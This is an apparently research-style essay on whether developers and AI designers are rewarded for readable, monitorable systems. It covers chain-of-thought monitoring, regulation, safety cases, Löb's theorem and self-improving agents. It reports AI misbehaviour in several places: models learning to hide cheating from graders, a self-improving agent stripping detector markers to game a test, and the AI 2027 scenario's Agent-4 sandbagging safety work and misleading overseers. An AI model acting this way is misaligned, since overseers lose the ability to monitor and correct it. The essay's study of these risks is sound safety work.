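*LLM Reasoning Is Latent* is more sceptical of the text's value. It recommends that researchers study a model's internal states by default, without assuming that the written reasoning is a faithful record. If this is right, switching to vectors would lose less than it seems. The two positions are partly compatible, because the text could be necessary for long calculations and still leave out much of what happens in easier ones.

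Several groups have since tried to measure readability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models they tested scored highly on both.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested whether one model could read another's reasoning and work out facts about its behaviour. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute per answer. A developer could choose this trade-off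 without inventing a new kind of network.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so the reassuring result from 2025 may not hold for newer models.

The costs measured so far use different units and come mostly from small models:

| Method | Model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list in place of COMPAS (Rudin) | No network; data in a table | About none in accuracy |
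| Most weights set to zero (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute, in training and use |
| Eight active neurons per layer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| Features from a fixed dictionary (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | 8–14 times the training compute |
| One output number per expert (Mankash and colleagues) | 274 million parameters | Roughly 0.75 times the compute of a dense model, or 5.5 times that of a standard mixture of experts |
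| Solutions that a small verifier can check (Kirchner and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | 60% accuracy instead of 80% |
| Separate solver and translator (Kim and Lee) | 7 billion parameters | 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, plus a second written solution |
| Text in place of Coconut's vectors | GPT-2 | About three times as many steps in mathematics, with higher accuracy; lower accuracy in planning |
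| Smaller model that reasons for longer | OpenAI's leading models of 2025 | More compute per answer |

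## What companies, customers and regulators reward

Developers will pay for a readable design only if they expect to get something back. Suppose a developer can do the same job with a readable design or an unreadable one. On cost alone, it should choose the readable one when

*r* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Here *r* is how much a readable design reduces the chance of a costly failure, *L* is what that failure would cost the developer, *C* is the extra cost of building and running the readable design, and *D* is the cost of finishing later. For example, if the chance of a $10 million failure falls from 3% to 1%, the readable design is worth up to $200,000 in extra work and delay.

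The developer incurs *C* and *D* immediately, while the saving is only expected and may come years later. Other people's decisions affect all four quantities, but usually for only one or two layers of a system.

### Laboratories

A laboratory learns a new model's benchmark scores within days of training it, and the public soon compares them with the scores of rival models. Benchmarks measure what the finished system can do, so they reward readability only where it improves performance. Competition also discourages delay. According to OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models had "a real competitive cost".

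Readable code helps when something breaks, often within days. This matters most for training code, because a bug there can end up in the model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the company may never notice the flaw, and must retrain the model to remove it. Google chose a readable scheduler function over a trained network partly because it was easier to debug.

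People get this benefit only if they read the code, and some now rarely do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they don't understand why. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood less, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not much faster. If researchers lose the skill of reading code, they have even less reason to ask for readable code.

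A serious failure can change a company's priorities within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which also read whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI was therefore willing to use more compute for oversight, but the increase is far smaller than for Mack and colleagues' readable models, which needed 8 to 14 times as much compute to train.

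### Code review when output doubles

Code review ought to reward clarity sooner than anything else, because authors have to wait when their code confuses the reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and the company accepts. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

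Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
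| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The pressure on reviewers did not lead to shorter changes. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance. That delay could have encouraged authors to make their code clearer, but the company dealt with the queue mainly by moving review to AI. Late in the study, it also began approving some changes automatically.

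The company's figures gave it no obvious reason to reverse course. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. They also did not measure the code's clarity, which could have improved or worsened without affecting their results. The company's experience may not be typical, because it had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects.

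Human reviewers now often read code with an AI's help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Code reviewed this way has to be clear enough for an AI to explain, which is an easier standard to meet than being clear to a person in a hurry. Review still affects an author within hours or days, but it covers only the code, and machines do a growing share of the reviewing.

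### Customers

Customers tend to pay for explanations when someone is entitled to demand them. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and many use scorecards in which each fact about an applicant adds or removes points. The lender can then find the reasons by looking at where the applicant lost points.

Elsewhere, buyers have often accepted opaque systems. American courts use COMPAS to predict rearrests, although Rudin's short list of rules does so about as well. Businesses pay for language models whose weights nobody can explain. Most Claude Code users probably didn't notice when it switched to the version of Bun in which agents had replaced half a million lines of code.

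American regulators have long expected banks to document their models and keep a record of problems. Bodkin and colleagues report that the 2026 revision of their guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has firmer guidance for a small loan model than for a language model that is much harder to understand.

A customer who has to maintain a program has a better reason to insist on readable code, and Google Cloud advertises AlphaEvolve's code as readable. Customers can reward legible code and clear reasons for individual decisions, though this may not affect a developer until a contract comes up for renewal or someone complains. Few customers can check whether the seller understands a model's weights.

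### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring an understandable design. Developers of systems for high-risk uses must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. As Bodkin and colleagues note, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly.

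An opaque network could probably meet these requirements if it came with clear instructions, known error rates and some guidance on interpreting its output. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that date and notes that some of the high-risk rules will not apply until 2028.

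California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release information about new models and report serious incidents to the state. It also covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, which is how a successor system would first be used. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can write a safety framework and report incidents without knowing how its model's weights produce any particular behaviour.

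Compulsory audits don't always examine how a system works. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups, which is possible without looking inside it.

In some other fields, the law requires people to show what they know. Nuclear operators, for example, have to pass examinations before they can run a reactor. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes AI developers stop unless they can show that they understand what they are building, so the researchers propose one, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If they failed, the company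 would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits would reveal at least one failure is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99%

If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits to reach the same chance. Nobody has yet shown that such audits work in a leading laboratory, but the audits would give staff a reason to prefer code and experiments they can explain. The proposal requires much less understanding of the weights. Staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or understand deep learning better than the rest of the industry does.

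### Safety cases and hidden reasoning

Laboratories have also made commitments of their own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea before deployment, proposing that developers should need structured safety documents to continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

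The guidelines affect readability mainly at the run-time layer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader gave low scores to reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model could learn to stop cheating, but it could also learn to cheat without mentioning it. When the grader sees only the actions and the final answer, training puts less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, so a separate monitor has a better chance of catching any cheating.

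Hiding the reasoning from the grader protects honesty more than clarity. A grader without access to the reasoning can't reward the model for making it easy to follow, so the text could still drift into shorthand that people can't understand. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, rewarding a model only for right answers made its written solutions harder for people to check.

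OpenAI has not always kept to the rule. It disclosed that graders had seen recent models' reasoning during some of their training. Its analysis found little sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI still aims to avoid the practice because it expects that enough of this training would make models harder to monitor.

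OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases and that it tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment. It says its stricter requirements slow down releases. If a model can fail such a test, developers have a direct reason to keep its reasoning informative, and testing during training gives them a result before training ends. But a model could pass because its written reasoning reveals what it is doing, even if nobody understands its weights.

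A shared rule could make this reward stronger. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a later statement, OpenAI proposed that the first milestone focus on how easy models are to monitor. If every developer has to wait, each one loses less by waiting, so *D* is smaller. The proposal still depends on rivals agreeing to it and on somebody defining the milestone.

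Other laboratories' pledges also concentrate on risk and safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's promise to make a case that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this promise. Google DeepMind said that internal councils would review its plans when a model reached certain warning levels. A company could keep either promise with an opaque model if it had strong enough evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it.

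Outside assessors may bring more attention to the weights. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi describes agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Goodfire, one of the four, will have interpretability researchers analyse the insides of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Zvi welcomes this but argues that the assessors will have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

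### Safety research done by AI

Automated research can also lower the cost of safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

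The best methods reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had not seen. For seven problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

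In a smaller trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The agent could choose only the training data, and the score covered only the ten problems.

The study also shows how to get readable methods from agents with little extra work. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, its purpose and the data it would use. The agent could not change the paper once the results were in. A separate AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. Nobody could check all 1,601 methods by hand, but a person could read the papers for the few that did best.

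An AI rated the complexity of each method in these papers, and the ratings rose over time for all ten problems. Later methods also scored better, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and performance was weaker or reversed. The agents seem to have added complications that didn't reliably help, and their score gave them no reason to remove any.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success, and that its results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A laboratory could then feel confident about an unsafe successor. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks could measure, so their success doesn't show whether agents can do work that is harder to measure. Their agents also worked on how models behave. A laboratory that wants agents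 to make weights easier to understand will need a way to score how understandable the weights are.

### Two worked examples

The break-even condition gives very different results for different layers. Suppose a company is about to spend $100 million on training a model, and each day of delay costs it $1 million. In the first case, it is deciding whether to make a piece of training code readable, and a hidden bug in that code could ruin the whole run. In the second, it is considering a design with more readable weights that needs eight times as much compute, the lower end of Mack and colleagues' estimate. A failure here would mean withdrawing the finished model and paying for damage. All the figures except Mack and colleagues' estimate are assumptions.

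| | Readable training code | Readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of failure, *r* | 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Company's loss from a failure, *L* | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Expected saving, *r* × *L* | $2 million | $200 million |
| Extra cost, *C* | $0.2 million | $700 million |
| Delay | 1 day | 100 days |
| Cost of delay, *D* | $1 million | $100 million |
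| Total cost, *C* + *D* | $1.2 million | $800 million |

The company should make the code readable, but a second day of delay would raise the cost to $2.2 million and reverse the decision. It should choose the readable weights only if a failure would cost it more than $8 billion or the design needed at most about twice the usual compute. The least certain figure is *r*, because nobody has measured how much readable weights would reduce the chance of a serious failure in a large model.

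A rule that made rivals wait too would remove much of what a company loses by delaying. That could make readable code worthwhile even if it took two days. The rule would make little difference to the decision about weights, because most of the cost there is compute. Better methods of training readable models would help more with that decision.

The condition also counts only the losses that the company itself would bear. Suppose the model's failure would do $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $2 billion. Reducing the chance of failure by 10 percentage points is then worth $1 billion to everyone together, more than the $800 million cost, but only $200 million to the company. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would have a reason to choose the readable weights even if no rule required them.

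## Whether an AI designer would want to understand its successor

A company that finds readable weights too expensive is unlikely to ask an AI designer for them, but the designer could have its own reasons to understand what it builds. Here, an AI designer "wants" to understand its successor if understanding would serve the goals that guide its choices, whether its developers intended those goals or training produced them by accident.

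### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

The program starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, such as the total reward the program can expect in future. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

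utility of switching to the new code now > utility of carrying on with the present code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches to a new design when it finds a proof that switching has higher utility than carrying on. Carrying on includes searching for something better, so the machine accepts a modest improvement only if it is worth more than waiting for a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve although a very different one would be better. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. In his example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the time the change takes.

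The machine can adopt only improvements whose value it can prove, and finding proofs takes a lot of computation. Its first searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer ones less time, halving the share with each extra bit. If the program it needs is 100 bits long, the search could take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as long as running that program alone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that there was no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived.

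Even a working Gödel machine might not understand its successor very well. Its proof would establish that switching to the successor is worthwhile, but might give no more insight than checking that Strassen's seven multiplications produce the correct matrix product. Understanding the successor might help the machine find a short proof, though, as understanding their models helped Gross and colleagues.

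### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A faster proof searcher is useful mainly because of the rewrites it will make later. To prove that those rewrites will help, the machine must show that whatever the new searcher proves is true, and the new searcher uses the same axioms as the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announces a draft of their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building such agents.

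Let *T* be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and write □φ for "*T* can prove φ". The arrow → means "implies". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system *T* can't prove that a statement φ would be true if *T* proved it, unless *T* can already prove φ. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *T* can prove this sentence, then φ."

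1. If *T* can prove *L*, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining that fact with *L* gives φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
2. Suppose that *T* also proves □φ → φ.
3. Together, these give □*L* → φ.
4. That is exactly what *L* states, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. *T* can therefore prove □*L*, and combining this with step 3 gives φ.

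The argument works for any φ. If *T* could prove □φ → φ for every statement, it could prove that 1 = 2.

Suppose a designer reasoning in *T* considers a successor that acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. The designer can prove from the successor's code that it will follow this rule. To conclude that the actions will be safe, the designer also needs to prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that all of those actions are safe, including any disastrous ones. A designer with consistent and accurate axioms therefore can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though the successor reasons exactly as the designer does.

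The designer could accept each proof after seeing it, because it could repeat the steps. But it would then have to check a proof every time the successor acted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want the designer to be able to approve a successor without predicting what it will do, because if the designer could predict its every action, the successor would hardly be more capable than the designer.

An AI designer can also trust its successor too much. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. Each version of the agent postpones the task because it can prove that the next version will get it done.

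### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, and after enough generations the axioms could not be weakened any further.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that stop the decline. In the first, each generation trusts the next on condition that a certain number doesn't encode a contradiction in a much stronger system, such as standard set theory. The agents can keep building equals indefinitely, but they end up believing that set theory contains a contradiction. In the second, an agent trusts its line of successors for an unknown number of steps, *k*, and its successor does so for *k* − 1. A mathematician outside the system can see that *k* could be as large as anyone likes, but it is unclear what the agent itself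 should take *k* to mean.

A designer could also limit the successor's powers. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), points out that the first agent can trust its successor more easily if the successor can only think and the first agent does all the acting. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for reasoning about beliefs so that Löb's theorem no longer follows, but this requires giving up some otherwise plausible assumptions.

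Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It counts an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self. In the paper's simplest result, an agent's expected payoff depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Any self-modification then has the same payoff as simply behaving in the modified way, so the agent never has a reason to prefer it.

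In that result, a single calculation fixes all the agent's future actions at the start, so the earlier self doesn't have to trust the later one. When the agent instead decides each action as it arises, the proof also requires the assumption that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. They describe all the results as sketches.

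Their condition on payoffs also excludes many cases that matter for legibility. If people approve only successors they can understand, an agent's payoff depends on how it works inside as well as on what it does. The same is true if one way of reaching a decision uses more compute than another.

Löb's theorem only prevents an AI designer from deriving complete trust in its own methods from its axioms. The designer could still rely on those methods without such a proof, as mathematicians rely on arithmetic without a proof of its consistency from weaker assumptions. Today's language models don't work from a fixed list of axioms in the first place.

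### Replacing the proof with tests

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses tests to find out whether the change helped. The agent is a program built around a language model. It can change the program, including its tools and the way it organises its work, but the model's weights stay fixed. The process is a loop:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, which starts with just one.
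2. The parent proposes a change to its own code and produces a modified copy.
3. The system tests the copy on programming tasks.
4. If the copy still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.
5. The loop repeats, and any agent in the archive can become a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they show that a system can improve itself a good deal without proving anything about its changes.

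The swap suggests that a designer under practical pressure will rely on tests rather than proofs. A coding test takes minutes or hours, while a proof that a change is useful would have to cover everything the new agent might later do. When testing is that quick, the designer gains little by waiting for a proof, or even for an explanation. But it then selects only for what the tests measure. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

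The system still benefits from legible code, because the model has to read the program to change it. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, may reward legible code more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it chooses agents using a measure based on their whole line of descendants. An agent with tangled code could do well on its current tasks but produce poor descendants, so this measure might favour code that is easy to improve.

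People chose how the Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents and maintains the archive, and it can't change those rules. A commenter in *seeking collaborators*, a discussion of Demski's research, suggests accepting a fixed outer level like this because it might make it easier to show that an AI will end up with desirable properties. Other developers are removing the fixed level. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them.

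*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. The base model stays frozen, and each change to a small add-on or the surrounding software must pass a statistical test that produces a certificate others can audit. All the changes share a fixed allowance for error. If the total is 5%, for example, the first change could have a 2.5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the next 1.25%, and so on. An auditor could confirm that each change met its limit without knowing why the change worked.

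### Agent-4 untangles its own circuits

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, describes an AI designer that wants to understand itself. Agent-4, built by a fictional company called OpenBrain, is better at AI research than any person. Its developers tried to train it to follow a written specification of its goals, but training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and its goals ended up different from theirs. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, Agent-4 figures out how its own neural network works. It then designs Agent-5, which is part neural network and part conventional program, with many of its weights rewritten in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code".

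In the scenario, Agent-4 reaches this result by first running huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks. It then extracts understandable programs that recognise images or predict text as well as GPT-2 did, finds out which techniques work on larger networks, and finally applies them to itself. Nobody has yet extracted such a program, so a readable one that predicted text as well as GPT-2 would be a good early sign that the scenario was on track.

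### Would understanding improve performance?

One reason the scenario gives is that gradient descent makes only small changes that help immediately, so it can settle on a design far from the best. Suppose a system scores 70, and replacing either of two parts alone lowers the score to 60, but replacing both raises it to 80. A search that changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements would stay at 70, while a designer that understood how the parts fit together could replace both at once.

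Training sometimes produces a network that uses a worse method than one people know, as seems to have happened with some of Huang and colleagues' small transformers. Understanding the network could help a designer find a better method, but so could exploration. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an agent that scored badly and build on it, and a version without this kind of exploration did worse. Understanding also has to be good enough to lead to a better design, and the digit-reading network whose weights GPT-6 Astra wrote did much worse than a trained one.

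The scenario's other performance argument is that language models often learn piecemeal rules where a general method would be better, most clearly in arithmetic. A model can call a calculator, but this takes time, so Agent-4 could build an exact one into its successor. Agent-4 might then find general methods for more complicated kinds of thinking.

This is convincing for arithmetic, since Michaud and colleagues have already recovered binary addition from a network. Putting such a program back into a large model is harder, because the model may learn to bypass it, as Somani's model did. It is also unclear how many skills have a compact general method. If many skills consist mostly of special cases, a complete rewrite would be as long and arcane as in the scenario.

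*AI 2027* adds an economic argument that may be stronger than either of these. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but together they speed up progress only about 50-fold because they lack the compute to run enough experiments. Studying circuits takes a lot of thought and relatively little compute. Suppose the copies have 20 ideas and testing each would occupy the company's computers for five days. If analysis can rule out 15 of the ideas first, it saves 75 days. A designer short of compute therefore has reason to understand large training runs before starting them, whatever its goals. For small changes that it can test in an hour, it might as well run the test.

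### A successor with the same aims

Agent-4 also needs to ensure that Agent-5 will pursue Agent-4's goals. Gradient descent gives Agent-4 no more assurance of this than it gave OpenBrain, and Agent-4 starts with the same limited knowledge of how goals work inside a network. If Agent-4 designs Agent-5's internals, it can build those goals in itself.

This reason applies to any designer that judges the future by its present goals. Such a designer would reject a change that made its successor perfectly satisfied with a different outcome. A designer that cared only about the score its successor would report might accept the change, since a successor with easier goals would report a better score. Current systems may also have no lasting goals that extend to their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their performance on coding tasks and does not check whether a new agent has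 the same aims as its parent.

The risk that a designer's aims will be lost grows with the number of generations. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping its designer's aims, and lost aims are never recovered, the original aims have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99.9% per generation, they have a 99% chance. A designer that expects a long line of successors has more reason to study how the next one works than a designer that expects to build only one.

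A designer that wants a faithful successor may not get one. Earlier in the scenario, copies of Agent-3 try to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's specification, but they can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up performance for safety. Agent-4 has an easier task in designing Agent-5, partly because it simplifies the goal. Its own drives conflict, and it isn't sure which ones count. It postpones most of those questions and builds Agent-5 around a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Even if Agent-4 had completely understood its own circuits, it would still have had to decide which drives to pass on.

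### When the designer has other aims

All of these reasons concern what the designer can read. In the scenario, Agent-3 understands the internal language Agent-4 thinks in no better than people understand Agent-3's. Agent-4 could understand Agent-5's code perfectly even if the code were useless to a human reader.

Agent-4 has reason to keep people from understanding its research, since they could use its discoveries to give it the goals they intended. When they ask for an explanation, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and makes its account more confusing than necessary. The scenario lists the difficulty of mechanistic interpretability as one reason the subject appeals to Agent-4, because it can more easily hide a plan in research that people can't follow.

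Hiding the design would also cause problems for the designer, because hundreds of thousands of its copies have to work on the same code and need to understand it even if people don't. They could keep a clear version for themselves and a confusing one for their overseers, but the two would have to match whenever anyone compared them. Unfamiliar concepts might obscure the design enough without any deliberate confusion. People would then find it hard to tell whether the designer was hiding something or had just explained a difficult idea badly.

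Overseers would need evidence that didn't depend on the designer's explanations. In the story, Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some safety research. Noise normally makes a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception, but they raise false alarms as well. Neither test requires anyone to understand Agent-4's circuits in detail. OpenBrain's leaders consider the evidence inconclusive, and the committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

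### When the designer shares its overseers' aims

A designer that shared its overseers' aims would have the same performance reasons to understand its successor. It would also want the successor's goals to match its own, which would be good for the overseers. Unlike a designer with different aims, it would gain from letting the overseers read the design if they value understanding the systems they run. It could define any unfamiliar concepts in the design, supply examples and choose the clearer of two equally good designs.

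An AI designer would also have reason to want its work checked. Training might have left it with aims slightly different from those its overseers intended, and it might not be able to detect this by examining itself. Someone reading its design for a successor might notice the problem. Demski and colleagues treat an AI's trust in people as a separate problem from people's trust in the AI. They want an AI that is content to let people modify it, without encouraging, preventing or manipulating them. People can make better-informed corrections to a successor whose design they can read.

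A readable design could also help a well-meaning designer prove its good faith. A designer with a secret plan could also claim to share people's aims, but the claim would be harder to fake if independent readers could use the design to predict how the successor would behave in new cases. The designer would have to keep its plan out of everything those readers could understand.

*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes a strategy of this kind in the scenario's other ending. The company first builds Safer-1, which does research but isn't trusted. Safer-1 reasons in written English, and the company uses special techniques to make that text an honest record. AI systems do most of the intellectual work, while people read the experiment reports and debate whether it is safe to continue. Safer-2 is still readable to people and has the right goals. Safer-3 uses a more advanced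 design that people can't follow, but Safer-2 can follow it and report back. Even in this hopeful ending, then, people understand the later successors only through another AI, which works as long as Safer-2 is honest and can spot what matters.

A designer that shared its developers' aims wouldn't always build a readable successor, either. OpenBrain's safety team proposes going back to Agent-3 and having it design a transparent system, even a less capable one. The leaders are interested, but their rival is only two months behind. A designer that shared all the leaders' priorities, including their fear of losing the race, might recommend the faster and less readable design in good faith.

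Much would depend on what it took to make the design readable. If the designer only had to write a clear explanation of a design it already understood, the work would be mostly thinking, which a system with thousands of copies could easily do. If it had to choose a different design, such as one that needed eight times as much compute to train, it would be using its overseers' scarcest resource. The overseers would have to tell it how much performance they were prepared to give up, because a designer that shared their aims would also have to share the balance they had struck between speed and understanding.
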